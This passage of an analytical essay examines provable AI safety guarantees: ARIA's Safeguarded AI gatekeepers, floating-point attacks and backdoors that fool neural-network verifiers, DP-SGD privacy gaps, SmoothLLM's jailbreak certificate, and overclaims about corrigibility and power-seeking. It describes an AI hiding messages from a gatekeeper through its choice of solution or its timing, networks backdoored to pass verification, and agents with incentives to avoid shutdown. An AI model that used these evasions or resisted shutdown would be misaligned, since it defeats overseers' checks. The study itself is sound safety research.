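With one step per second and an ε of one in a million, this gives 96.5% for a ten-hour day. Over a year of such days it gives about two in a million, which is vacuous. To reach 99.9% for a single day, ε must be below about one in 36 million. No theorem provides that number, and to support it with 95% confidence the company would have to watch the warehouse for about 108 million steps without finding an error in the model. That would take one robot 3,000 days or a hundred robots a month. The company now has to count model errors instead of collisions, which helps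 if model errors are easier to notice. But the observations support this number only if the robot later meets the same kinds of situation, and a policy trained inside the model will tend to exploit whatever the model wrongly permits, as policies exploit errors in a learned reward.

The most general reply from Dalrymple and colleagues is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit. This is right, and it is a good reason to write the model down. They add that an AI could carry out complicated dangerous plans only if the world can be modelled accurately. This argument is weaker, because a dangerous plan needs accurate predictions only about its own steps, whereas the world model has to be right about every plan that the verifier might approve. The AI's knowledge may also be in a form that nobody can audit. Dalrymple and colleagues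 themselves doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both interpretable and highly accurate.

Ammann's last safeguard is a runtime monitor, which compares sensor readings with what the model allows and switches to a cautious backup when they disagree. Hatfield-Dodds approves of monitors but says they would be pointless if anyone believed there was a guarantee. This is wrong for a conditional guarantee, because the monitor checks whether the condition holds. But it must detect a failure early enough for the backup to work. If the robot first sees the jogger at five metres, the monitor detects at once that the model is wrong, but the robot still hits the jogger while braking. With sensors that reached eight metres, it would stop in time.

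### What the specification leaves out

A robot can meet the specification of never touching anyone while moving and still park in front of a fire exit. The company can add rules about fire exits and other hazards, but it cannot prove that the list is complete. Safe behaviour is even harder to specify for more general systems. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on countless facts about the world, and "harm" has disputed borderline cases. If the rule instead forbids advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful, checking it requires a reliable way to read the chatbot's beliefs. A simpler measurable substitute may track harm well until a capable system starts optimising against it.

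Ammann replies that a specification need not capture everything people value. It can rule out certain states and leave the rest to other methods, as safety engineers have always done. AI can help by proposing cases that the rules overlook, and outsiders can criticise the rules because they are explicit. Both points are reasonable, but they make premise 2 easier to examine without making it true.

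The dispute about DNA synthesis machines shows how much depends on the choice of specification. Hatfield-Dodds took Tegmark and Omohundro's *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) to require a proof that each sequence is safe for humans, which he says would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro replied under Ammann's post that they had instead meant that a biosafety board would list permitted sequences and the machine would provably make only those. Engineers could plausibly verify such a machine, but the board would have to judge which sequences are safe, and a laboratory that designs a new sequence would have to wait for its approval.

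However, the 2024 paper, which Omohundro co-wrote, also describes an AI agent that verifies, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful uses stays below a set limit. This is close to what Hatfield-Dodds objected to. Ammann outlines how part of it might work. To show that a virus cannot infect people, one would check each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells and prove that no pair lets the virus in. She says this is beyond current capabilities. Even if it worked, the method would reject some useful gene therapies, and it would approve a virus that destroys wheat because it only checks for human infection.

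### Proofs about systems with large networks

Hatfield-Dodds argues that formal tools cannot handle the weights of even a small language model of a few billion parameters. Treating the computer's rounded numbers as exact real numbers would simplify the proof, but he thinks it would make the conclusion irrelevant. Omohundro and Ammann largely agree with him about large networks. They propose verifying the network's outputs instead. The AI submits a solution with a proof that it meets the specification, and a gatekeeper, a small program between the AI and the world, lets the solution through only if the proof is valid. A few hundred lines of code can check a proof, even if finding it is very hard.

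Ammann describes a gatekeeper for physical systems that works much like Oh and colleagues' safety filter, with which they recorded no violations. It lets a robot make a move only if the robot could still stop in time afterwards, whatever people do that the world model allows for. Each guarantee therefore has to cover only a short period.

This would mean the warehouse company no longer had to show that its network's values are accurate. A badly trained network could make the robot slow or useless, but could not make it hit anyone as long as the sensors, the brakes and the world model were as described. If the model also includes the possibility of a person behind any shelf, the gatekeeper slows the robot at blind corners, where tests gave the company little evidence.

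A gatekeeper can still let through something dangerous that the specification doesn't mention, such as a hidden message. Suppose the AI puts 20 deliveries in order and every order is acceptable. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders, so its choice can carry 61 bits of information to an accomplice. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that only one solution meets the specification. The AI can then only give that solution or decline, which conveys at most one bit. A commenter pointed out that the AI could still send a message by varying how long it takes to answer. For many tasks, proving uniqueness would also be much harder than proving safety, and Ammann allows a limit on the number of acceptable solutions instead.

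Proofs are taking less work to produce. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, according to *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA also cites a 2025 benchmark in which ordinary language models had to write programs to meet 12,504 formal specifications and prove the programs correct. They succeeded on 82% of the tasks in one verification language, 44% in a second and 27% in a third, and models have improved since. The benchmark supplied the specifications, though. Dickson had predicted that AI would help most with proofs and much less with modelling and specification, which he thinks are harder. Ammann expects AI assistants to help with those too, by suggesting parts of a model and finding counterexamples, while people keep the final say.

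### The system that arrives

Dickson's remaining objection is that a buyer who receives a proof and a machine cannot easily tell whether the proof describes that machine. The machine might have a manufacturing defect or a back door. Ammann replies that cryptographic methods can tie a certificate to a particular system and show that nobody has altered it, provided the hardware is also trustworthy.

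Cryptography works well for checking software, since two copies of a program are either identical or not, but it is much less useful for checking brakes. If wear reduces the robot's braking to 0.8 metres per second squared, it needs 2.5 metres and 2.5 seconds to stop, and a person walking towards it can cover 3.75 metres in that time. Together they need 6.25 metres, but only five are available. The robot's software would still match its certificate. Only an inspection of the brakes would reveal the problem, and the company would have to repeat that inspection for as long as the robot runs.

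*Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's 2026 thesis for ARIA's programme, lists this premise among the open challenges. She writes that a party who did not carry out the verification needs good reason to believe that a proof is about the system in question and not another.

### Stronger and weaker versions of the claim

In *Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI*, Tegmark and Omohundro argue that even a superintelligent AI cannot do what is provably impossible, and that powerful hardware should run only programs that come with proofs of compliance. A theorem about a program rules out certain behaviour only on a machine that works as the theorem's model describes, so an intelligent adversary can attack the machine without having to disprove the theorem. Dalrymple and colleagues note that hackers have already compromised formally verified systems by exploiting their hardware's physical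 properties. Tegmark and Omohundro propose verifying the hardware as well, down to the sensors and memory chips, which again requires a model of the physics.

The 2024 paper, which both of them also signed, is more hedged. It allows bounds on probabilities, several competing world models and uncertainty about each of them, and it presents its methods as a portfolio. Ammann states outright in a post that the approach does not promise 100% safety. Yet the 2024 paper argues in its abstract that the approach is necessary and that the main alternatives are inadequate. One commenter who works on these methods said "guaranteed safe" is a misnomer if the approach is only one layer of protection among several.

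Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates describe narrow, well-understood domains when they discuss feasibility, and the dangers of advanced AI in general when they discuss importance. He adds that different people often make the two arguments. But Ammann restricts the approach to domains without chaotic dynamics and also co-wrote the 2024 paper, whose examples include an agent that "verifiably" stabilises the climate. The complaint is fair, and readers should check which domain each claim is about.

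### ARIA's programme

The largest attempt in this literature to build these systems is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that ARIA started in 2024 with Dalrymple as director. The original plan was to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries behind a gatekeeper, and so build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only this way. *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (University of Oxford, April 2025) announced that nine teams across the UK would work on applications.

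ARIA has since changed the plan considerably. In November 2025 it cancelled an £18 million project to develop specialised AI for the programme. Dalrymple wrote in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he expected ordinary frontier models to acquire most of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA then dropped the second round of funding for physical applications but let existing projects finish. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has also become less likely. The programme now builds open-source tools that AI agents can use to write and check proofs, and is applying them first to cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, eight cybersecurity projects share £22 million. The programme ends in late 2027.

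Some of the earlier work continues. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists theory teams that are developing languages for world models, specifications and certificates. A certificate shows that a controller combined with a world model meets its specification. A team working on pharmaceutical supply chains interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of its processes. Premise 1 requires this groundwork, so much of the labour comes before any proof.

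Software is a sensible place to start, because programs are easier to model than warehouses. But a commenter on Ammann's post argued that better software security, though welcome, is not really an AI safety agenda. Others replied that it would make powerful models harder to steal, and one of ARIA's aims is to contain AI agents. Both would improve safety, but they are much narrower than a guarantee about what an advanced AI will do in the world.

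ARIA's call for proposals warns that even with these proofs, the specification may be incomplete, the threat model may omit real attacks, and the parts of the computer that the proof assumes work correctly may fail. For example, a compiler can introduce a flaw into a program whose source code is correct. The proofs also don't cover attacks that deceive staff, exploit misconfigured systems, tamper with suppliers or physically eavesdrop on hardware. ARIA estimates that attacks using none of these methods account for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks, so perfect proofs for all the world's software would still leave most of that cost.

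To test the premises, ARIA planned to pay an independent team to attack the software that other teams build. In each eight-week cycle, the builders have six weeks to write and verify a component, and the attackers, who can watch the whole process, have one week to break it. A successful attack on correctly verified software would show which premise was false, but a failed attack is weaker evidence because real attackers have more than a week.

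## Machine-learning guarantees that failed in running systems

ARIA planned to have attackers look for false premises in its verified software. Other researchers have already found false premises behind robustness certificates for image classifiers, privacy guarantees for training data, and a certified defence for chatbots, although the mathematics was correct in all three cases.

### Robustness certificates and exact arithmetic

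A change too small for people to notice can make a neural network misclassify an image. A robustness certificate rules this out for one image and changes up to a stated size. For example, it may guarantee that a network still classifies a handwritten 3 as a 3 if each pixel changes by at most 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1. Given enough time, a complete verifier either proves such a property or finds a counterexample, but an incomplete one may do neither.

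Most verifiers treat the network as a function on exact real numbers. Computers use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits and round off the rest, so a sum can depend on the order in which its terms are added. In double precision, 10²⁰ + 2,020 − 10²⁰ comes to 0 when computed from left to right, because 10²⁰ + 2,020 rounds back to 10²⁰. If the computer subtracts the two large numbers first, it gets the correct answer, 2,020.

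Rounding errors in a trained network are usually tiny, but some certificates rest on even smaller margins. The network chooses the label with the highest score. If the score for "3" leads by at least 0.0000001 in exact arithmetic on every permitted version of the image, the verifier's proof that the label cannot change is correct. But in the running network, a rounding error of 0.000001 can still put another label ahead.

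Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, searched for such cases. They trained small networks on handwritten digits and on photographs of objects, and checked them with MIPVerify, a complete verifier. From each set they took 32 images that the verifier had certified and adjusted the brightness of each until it was only just certifiable. They then looked for a permitted change to the image that altered the label when the network ran. They repeated this for five standard ways of computing the network's convolutions, the layers that slide small filters across an image.

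Jia and Rinard's attacks succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases, 16 with digits and 66 with photographs. Of these, 32 relied on a convolution method that is faster but produces larger rounding errors. A single success refutes a certificate, but the success rate is weak evidence about ordinary images, since Jia and Rinard had deliberately moved theirs to the edge of what the verifier would certify. CROWN, an incomplete verifier that uses looser bounds, certified 29 of the 32 original digits and none of the borderline versions. Its looser bounds protected it here, although Jia and Rinard could fool it too once they were free to design the network.

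Jia and Rinard reject the idea of verifying a network for changes of up to 0.1 and claiming robustness only up to 0.09999, because nothing shows that the difference is large enough to cover the rounding errors. A verifier could use exact fractions, but this would probably be too slow, and the network in use would also have to calculate exactly. It could instead bound the rounding errors and include the bound in the proof. This is more practical, but the proof then covers only one way of computing the network, so a faster convolution method or a less precise chip would need a new analysis. A third option is to restrict the network's numbers to a coarse grid, so that rounding to the grid removes every error. This solves the problem completely, but researchers knew much less about how to train robust networks of this kind.

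Randomized smoothing, which can certify networks too large for most verifiers, had a similar problem. It adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes the most common label. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the most common label appears with probability *p*, the theorem guarantees that label for any change smaller than σΦ⁻¹(*p*), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and *p* = 99%, the limit is 1.16, measured as the straight-line distance between two images. The theorem assumes that the noise is exactly normal. On a computer, the rounded sum of pixel and noise can retain a trace of the original pixel, and this trace can affect the classifier's output. In 2023 Voráček and Hein gave an example with a certified distance of 1.26 and a misclassified input 0.8 away. They also published a corrected procedure that runs at essentially the same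 speed and gives matching certificates for the classifiers they tested.

### Networks designed to pass verification

A supplier can deliberately design an unsafe network so that rounding errors get it approved. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi et al., 2021) describes networks containing a switch that the verifier, MIPVerify, misses because of rounding. Two very large weights cancel, leaving a 1 that turns the switch on. The running network adds the 1 last, so it is not lost to rounding. The verifier's solver adds the terms in a different order and loses the 1, so it calculates that the switch can never turn on. MIPVerify was wrong in every test, across 8,500 combinations of settings with three different solvers.

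They then built the switch into a digit classifier as a back door. When one corner pixel is slightly brighter than usual, the network outputs the next digit up. The change is well within the permitted 0.1, so an attacker can make the network misclassify every test image. MIPVerify reported that an attacker could do this for 4.38% of the images, the same as for the network without the back door.

Zombori and colleagues' defence is to change every weight at random by up to one part in a billion before verification. The accuracy of the network without the back door stays at 98.11%, but the enormous weights no longer cancel. In about half of the altered networks, the back door stops working. In one where it still worked, the verifier detected it for 98.3% of the test images. An approval body could therefore alter a network, verify the altered version and approve only that version. This takes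 little effort, but they offer it only against their own attack and expect that other attacks are possible.

By 2025 researchers had built networks that give the labels a verifier predicts in one environment and swap them in another. These networks mislead even verifiers that control their own rounding errors, because such verifiers bound the output of the ideal network, and the rounded network's output can fall outside those bounds. Ammann's proposal to tie a certificate to a system cryptographically would not help if the certificate covered only the weights, since the weights are the same in both environments. The certificate would also have to specify the software, the chip and the order of the additions, an order that may vary between runs on parallel hardware.

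Some of the verifiers' papers warned readers. According to Zombori and colleagues, Reluplex, an early verifier, uses floating-point arithmetic for speed, and its paper discusses the problem. They report that the developers of another verifier, nnenum, deliberately made the same tradeoff. Most papers left the assumption unstated. A specialist in numerical computing could have noticed the omission, but would have needed the code that runs the network to tell whether it mattered. A customer who was told only that the network was "robust to changes of 0.1" could not have noticed it.

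### Wrong verdicts in the verification competition

Verifiers also make mistakes on networks that nobody designed to fool them. The annual International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) runs competing verifiers on the same problems. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the previous edition, in which eight teams took part. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results, which cover thirteen tools and 3,373 problems in the main track. Tools gain 10 points for a correct answer and lose 150 for an incorrect one.

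Eight of the thirteen tools had at least one result that the organisers counted as incorrect:

| Tool | Problems solved | Incorrect results or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 94 |
| CORA | 1,776 | 1 |
| ACT | 1,558 | 10 |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 14 |
| nnenum | 1,378 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 559 | 2 |
| Agate | 254 | 955 |

These counts are a poor measure of how often a verifier gives a false guarantee. They include cases where a tool correctly reported a violation but failed to supply a valid counterexample. Agate's developer blames a last-minute bug of this kind for part of its poor result. The table also makes no distinction between a false alarm, which takes up some of an engineer's time, and a false "the property holds", which can put an unsafe network into service. The counts also miss errors, because nobody knows the right answer to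 most problems in advance and the organisers discover a false "holds" only if another tool finds a counterexample.

Two sets of problems partly solve this. One consists of 100 networks built from logic formulas whose answers the designer knows. The other, SoundnessBench, has 60 problems, some with counterexamples that the usual search methods are unlikely to find. By contrast, a set based on image transformers leaves out most problems with known counterexamples, and its designers warn that it may not reveal unsound verifiers.

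Five tools had no recorded errors. One of them, Vibecheck, came second overall with 3,108 problems solved, and its developers made it in two months with an AI coding tool. This is an impressive record for a largely AI-written program, but it would not include errors that nobody could catch.

A tool can also report that a property holds without having proved it. SobolBox samples inputs, estimates the range of the outputs and reports that a property holds if no violation lies in that range. Its developer calls such answers "high-confidence but unsound", but the competition credited SobolBox with 204 of them, and anyone who read only the scores would take them for proofs.

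The organisers also changed how they treat rounding. In earlier years, a counterexample could exceed the input limits by a small tolerance, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another received credit for refuting it. From 2026, the input must meet the original limits exactly. If the output misses a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool that found the input still gets its points, but the organisers don't penalise a tool that reported "holds". To settle these cases consistently, they run every network in one fixed version of the software. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the verdicts reproducible but cannot make them independent of the software. If a company runs its network on different software, the verdict applies to a slightly different program from the one the company uses.

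In the long run, the organisers want tools that report "holds" to also output a proof that a separate program could check. Checking the proof would catch bugs in the verifier, but it would not cover rounding in the deployed network unless the proof accounted for it. Proving a property already takes a lot of computing time. The designer of one set of problems ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 tasks, with up to 1,000 seconds for each. The tasks used six image classifiers that researchers had trained specifically to be certifiable. α,β-CROWN failed to finish 2,994 tasks, including 14% of the tasks for the hardest network.

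### Privacy guarantees and shuffled data

A training procedure has (ε, δ)-differential privacy if adding or removing one person's record can raise the probability of any outcome to at most e^ε times what it was, plus δ. The smaller ε and δ are, the less anyone can learn from the trained model about whether the training data included that person's record.

The standard way to train a neural network with this guarantee is DP-SGD, which Abadi and colleagues introduced in 2016. At each step, the program takes a random batch of records and calculates how each would change the model. It shrinks any change above a fixed size, adds the changes together and adds random noise to the total. The noise hides each record's contribution. Choosing the batch at random hides it further, because an observer doesn't know which steps a given record affected.

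The usual privacy calculation assumes Poisson sampling, in which every record enters each batch independently with a fixed probability. Most programs instead shuffle the data and cut it into batches of equal size. They do this because picking random records from a data set too large for memory is slow, and because much machine-learning hardware and software works badly with batches of varying size. *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (2024) describes how leading implementations often shuffled the data but reported the guarantee for Poisson sampling.

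Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024), in *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?*, calculated how much this could weaken the privacy guarantee. They considered a single pass through the data in 10,000 batches, with δ at one in a million and a noise level σ of 0.5. With Poisson sampling, ε is below 1.96, so one person's record can make an outcome at most about 7 times as likely, ignoring δ. With shuffling, ε is above 10.994, which allows a factor of nearly 60,000. With the data in a fixed order, ε is 10.997, so shuffling adds almost no protection in the worst case.

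They illustrate this with an example in which the person of interest's record contributes +1 and every other record contributes −1. Shuffled batches are all the same size, so before noise is added, every batch without this person has the same total. The total for the batch with the person's record is higher by 2, or by 1 if a blank has replaced the record. The other records therefore help reveal which batch to examine, which they don't do under Poisson sampling.

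At a noise level of 0.4, their formulas imply that some batch will be at least 2.17 above the usual total in about 34% of runs with the person's record, but in only 0.2% of runs without it. The Poisson calculation gives an ε of 4 with a δ of about one in 85,000. If that guarantee held, this would happen in no more than 11% of runs with the record.

Chua and colleagues state that this is a worst case, which assumes that everyone else in the data helps the attacker and that the attacker sees the result of every step as well as the final model. The size of the problem also depends on the noise. At a noise level of 1.3, ε is below 0.031 for Poisson sampling and above 0.26 for shuffling. The reported figure is too low by a factor of more than eight, but an ε of 0.26 would still be strong protection. At a large enough ε, shuffling has the smaller δ, so the Poisson figure can also be pessimistic.

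To measure how much privacy a particular training run loses, an auditor plants a record, trains the model with and without it many times, and measures how well an observer can tell the two cases apart. This gives a lower limit on the privacy loss, ε, so an audit can refute a guarantee but cannot confirm it. *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* audited models trained with shuffling and found that their privacy had been overstated by up to a factor of four. The gap varied with batch size and with what the observer could see.

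A developer can fix a mismatch between code and theorem by changing the code or by using a theorem that covers it. *Scalable DP-SGD* (2024) changes the code, distributing Poisson sampling across many machines, and reports no known earlier use of Poisson sampling for DP-SGD on massive data sets. *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (2026) instead analyses shuffling directly, because practical implementations use it. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) notes that many large-scale implementations still prefer shuffling for efficiency. This is harmless as long as the reported ε is calculated for shuffling.

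Readers of the original paper could have noticed this mismatch, because Abadi and colleagues wrote that they shuffled the data in practice and assumed independent sampling "for ease of analysis". One widely used software library includes a reminder of the assumption, and a 2023 survey called the practice "common, though inaccurate". But readers could not tell from the paper how much the mismatch mattered, and for eight years most of the field treated it as negligible. People who saw a model's reported ε could not have noticed the mismatch unless the sampling scheme was also reported.

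### A certified defence for chatbots

Jailbreaking a chatbot means making it give an answer that its developer trained it to refuse. Some attacks do this by adding a string of characters, often meaningless to people, to a harmful request. *SmoothLLM* (2023) describes a defence that adapts randomized smoothing to text. The defence makes *N* copies of the prompt, changes a random share of the characters in each and sends every copy to the model. It then checks whether the attack worked on each copy and returns an answer that agrees with the majority result.

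The certificate gives the probability that this defence stops an attack:

Σ (*N* choose *t*) α^*t* (1 − α)^(*N*−*t*)

The sum runs from *t* = *N*/2, rounded up, to *N*, and α is the probability that the attack fails on a single altered copy. The formula is the ordinary probability of winning a vote among independent voters. Finding α is the difficult part, and the theorem does it by assuming that the prompt is "*k*-unstable", meaning the attack always fails once at least *k* characters of the added string have changed.

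Suppose a prompt has 200 characters, half of them in the added string, and the defence changes 10% of the characters in each copy. About ten of the changes in each copy fall in the added string. If the attack fails after five changes (*k* = 5), α is above 99%, and with eleven copies the attack succeeds less than once in a billion attempts. If the attack fails only after fifteen changes (*k* = 15), α is below 2% and the defence almost never works. The defender therefore has to know *k* for attacks that nobody has tried yet.

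The certificate is even more sensitive to the assumption that five or more changes always stop the attack. If the attack still works on 40% of the copies with that many changes, α falls to about 60% and the attack gets through about one time in four. If it works on 55% of all copies, a majority vote stops it about 37% of the time with eleven copies and only about 16% of the time with 101. Adding copies weakens the defense in this case because each copy is more likely than not to let the attack through, and a larger vote is more likely to reflect that.

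The premise is plausible for strings that an automated search has tuned character by character, since a few changes can ruin them. It is much less plausible for attacks in ordinary language, because a persuasive paragraph with some spelling mistakes is still persuasive, and language models are good at reading misspelt text. The theorem concludes that a defence which changes characters defeats the attack, but the premise already assumes that changing characters does this, and the proof adds only the counting of votes.

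This failure was the easiest of the three in this section to find by reading. The premise is in the first sentence of the proposition, and *SmoothLLM* repeats it when discussing what the certificate guarantees. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) restates the theorem and its proof with the same premise. A reader needed some experience of how jailbreaks work to spot the problem, but did not need the code. Someone who knew only that the defence came with a certificate would have had no reason to suspect that the certificate excluded whole classes of attack.

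Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, write that the premise "rarely holds in practice" and replace it with a weaker one: an attack may succeed after *k* or more changes, but with probability at most ε (a different ε from the one in differential privacy). In the example above, ε would be 40%, and the certificate would guarantee stopping about three attacks in four. That figure is far less impressive, but it can be true of real attacks. They apply the weaker premise to attacks in ordinary language as well as to tuned strings.

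The new certificate depends on a value of ε obtained by fitting a model to the measured success rates of known attacks. This is a clear improvement because it makes the premise testable. But an attacker who knows about the defence can look for wording that survives the changes, and the success rates of older attacks don't limit how well that wording will work. A developer who relies on the new certificate would have to measure ε again whenever a new kind of attack appears.

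## When a report says more than the theorem

Most people who rely on a guarantee see only a report of the theorem behind it, and have to hope that the report's writer allowed for the theorem's premises. An overclaim is a report that leads a competent reader to believe more than the result supports. The report may be a title, an abstract, a sales brochure, a citation or a line in a safety case. A competent reader knows the field's vocabulary and carefully reads whatever the writer has addressed to them, but does not check the proofs.

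### Overclaims, errors, simplifications and misuse

A report can overclaim without containing a false sentence. Suppose the warehouse company prints this in its brochure: "Our route planner is based on a method with a proved collision probability below one in a million." The company can defend this sentence because the theorem covers the exact table and the network approximates that table. But readers will conclude that the robot in the aisle has this collision probability, which nobody has proved for a robot that runs a network.

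An error can make a report claim more than the theorem proves, so the same sentence can be both an error and an overclaim. For example, Nayebi writes "mean-squared error" in an abstract about a theorem that needs a worst-case error, so the abstract states a result that nobody has proved.

A simplification is fair if readers would draw the same conclusion after learning what the writer left out. The company needn't mention that its computer rounds the numbers in the table, because the rounding barely changes the bound. But it was unfair to leave rounding out of reports on the image classifiers whose certificates failed because of it.

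A reader who misuses a report is at fault for the misuse. If the company prints all three premises next to the number and an insurer copies only the number, the insurer overclaims once it passes the number on to somebody else, but the company has not overclaimed. This is true whether or not anyone meant to mislead.

Overclaims about theorems tend to arise in these ways:

- The writer leaves a premise out of the abstract and states it only in the body.
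- Readers take a formal term in its ordinary sense. "Safely interruptible" is an example, since an agent can meet the definition and be indifferent to damage to itself.
- The writer describes a toy setting as if it were the real one.
- Somebody cites the result without its conditions, and later writers copy the citation.

Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt described related habits in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018). They call mathematics "mathiness" when it impresses readers without making anything clearer. One of their examples is the paper that introduced Adam, a popular method for training neural networks. Its convergence theorem assumes a convex loss, although people mostly use Adam on neural networks, whose losses are not convex. Other researchers later found a mistake in the proof, but even a correct proof would not have covered neural networks. Another example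 is a paper of Steinhardt's own. Lipton and Steinhardt also object to suggestive definitions, in which a researcher gives a technical quantity an everyday name and readers assume the everyday meaning applies, though no one has argued that it does.

AI tools can drop conditions as well. In 2025 Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the scientific texts they summarised. In a direct comparison, the odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries written by people. A theorem's conditions are the kind of detail that a summary leaves out, but the study wasn't about theorems and the models it tested are now old.

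### An abstract about "arbitrarily advanced" agents

In the abstract of his 2019 paper, Holtman writes that his safety layer makes "arbitrarily advanced" utility maximisers corrigible, and he counts any future artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities roughly as broad as a person's) among them. In the same abstract, he restricts the proofs to non-hostile universes and warns that a hostile universe may contain forces strong enough to break the safety features.

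Two researchers objected to this abstract in an online discussion in 2021. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had co-written the 2015 paper that set out the requirements for corrigibility, had not yet read Holtman's paper, but he thought its claims very large and advised readers not to take them at face value. Alexander Turner, then at Oregon State University, had read about six pages. He objected that Holtman called an agent corrigible after showing only that it satisfied a formal property, which might or might not produce corrigible behaviour. Turner read the abstract as a claim about what very advanced agents would do once deployed. He also asked how AIXI, an idealised theoretical agent, would distinguish a person pressing the shutdown button from a rock falling on it.

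Holtman replied that he had stated a boundary condition in the abstract and discussed such conditions at length in the 35-page paper. He had defined six properties, five of them from the 2015 paper, and used "corrigible" as shorthand for an agent that provably has all six. Mathematicians constantly give ordinary words technical meanings in this way, as with "field". He suspected that his critics wanted a proof of perfect safety in all circumstances, which nobody can supply. His own techniques would leave a low but real risk.

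Turner recommended the convention he used in his own work. He wrote "POWER" for a quantity he had defined mathematically and "power" for the everyday idea, and then argued separately that POWER was a reasonable stand-in for power. Holtman thought this was too far from normal mathematical writing. He added that people who dislike a definition will complain about it however it is typeset.

Holtman is right that his critics judged the paper before finishing it and that shorthand is normal. But shorthand works only for readers who have seen the definition. In the abstract, he explains "corrigible" in ordinary words, as not resisting changes to the agent's goals. A reader couldn't tell from this that he means six formal properties.

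Another boundary condition matters more than the one Holtman stated. Elsewhere in his reply, he mentions that an agent that learns about its world can make prediction mistakes, which can weaken the safety layer. The agent in his proofs cannot make such mistakes by definition. Readers will take "non-hostile" to exclude attackers, not learning. "Arbitrarily advanced" is also misleading, because people expect an advanced agent to have learned a great deal. The abstract therefore overclaims, although the body of the paper is much more careful. Holtman later found that researchers used "corrigibility" in many different senses, and he has tried to avoid the word since.

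### Theorems as evidence of danger

Writers can overclaim about danger as easily as about safety. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) asked what an agent's best policy looks like when nobody knows which reward function it has. The paper appeared at a major conference in 2021 and became one of the best-known formal papers about dangerous AI.

Suppose a robot can end up permanently in one of three states: switched off, at the charging dock or at the packing station. One state earns 10 points per step, another 5 and the third 0. There are six ways to assign these rewards, and "switched off" gets the 10 in only two of them. A robot that cares enough about the long run will avoid being switched off in the other four. With a hundred possible end states, it avoids shutdown in 99% of the assignments.

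Turner and colleagues generalise this count in their proofs. They say that something holds for "most" reward functions if, for every reward function, at least as many rearrangements of its rewards favour it as oppose it. They define the POWER of a state as the reward per step that the best policy can collect after leaving that state, averaged over many reward functions. If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state has a POWER of 1/2. An agent that can choose among three end states, and cares only about the long run, has a POWER of 3/4.

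The theorems assume a finite number of states, an agent that sees the whole state, and a policy that is exactly optimal. They also assume a symmetry in which the options available after one action include a copy of those available after the other. Without such conditions, the action with more POWER may not be the one that is usually optimal. In one of the paper's examples, going north gives the agent a choice of three end states, while going north-east gives it only two of the three but reaches them sooner. Going north has more POWER (3/4 against 2/3), but it is the best choice only a third of the time.

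Randomness can also destroy the symmetry, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a ghost in Pac-Man moves at random. If the player dies now, the game is certain to end on one particular screen. A player who survives can't be certain of reaching any particular screen, so the options after surviving no longer include a copy of the option of dying. The people in the company's warehouse also move unpredictably, so the symmetry may fail there too.

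Turner and colleagues state their caveats prominently. They write that their results "do not mathematically *prove* that hypothetical superintelligent AI agents will seek power". They note that learned policies are rarely optimal and that agents in most real tasks see only part of the situation, but they expect the main conclusions to generalise anyway. They also suggest that optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of everyone else, but label this a conjecture.

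The abstract is fair on most of these points, since it mentions optimal policies, Markov decision processes and symmetries. The phrase "most reward functions" is more misleading. The proofs count every rearrangement equally, but readers will naturally think of the reward functions that people might write. A designer who gives the robot its highest reward for switching off when asked has chosen an arrangement from the minority, and the theorem has no bearing on how hard that is. Turner and colleagues concede in a footnote that designers may be more likely to specify some rearrangements than others.

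Turner had told Holtman that he avoided using the ordinary, lower-case word "power" in the claim that optimal policies tend to "seek power", because readers might think he had proved the claim in that sense. But his own paper is titled "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power", and its abstract uses the ordinary word throughout.

### How the conditions disappeared

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the result to agents that are not optimal. Its abstract first summarises the earlier paper as showing that, in fully observable environments, most reward functions have an optimal policy that seeks power. This summary omits the symmetry condition, which matters even in fully observable environments, as the example with the two roads shows. The abstract of *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and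 Kramar, 2023) refers to results that show power-seeking incentives "for most reward functions", but doesn't mention that these results concern optimal policies in finite environments. Abstracts have to be short, and all these authors know the original theorem well (two of them helped to prove it), but their readers may not know its conditions.

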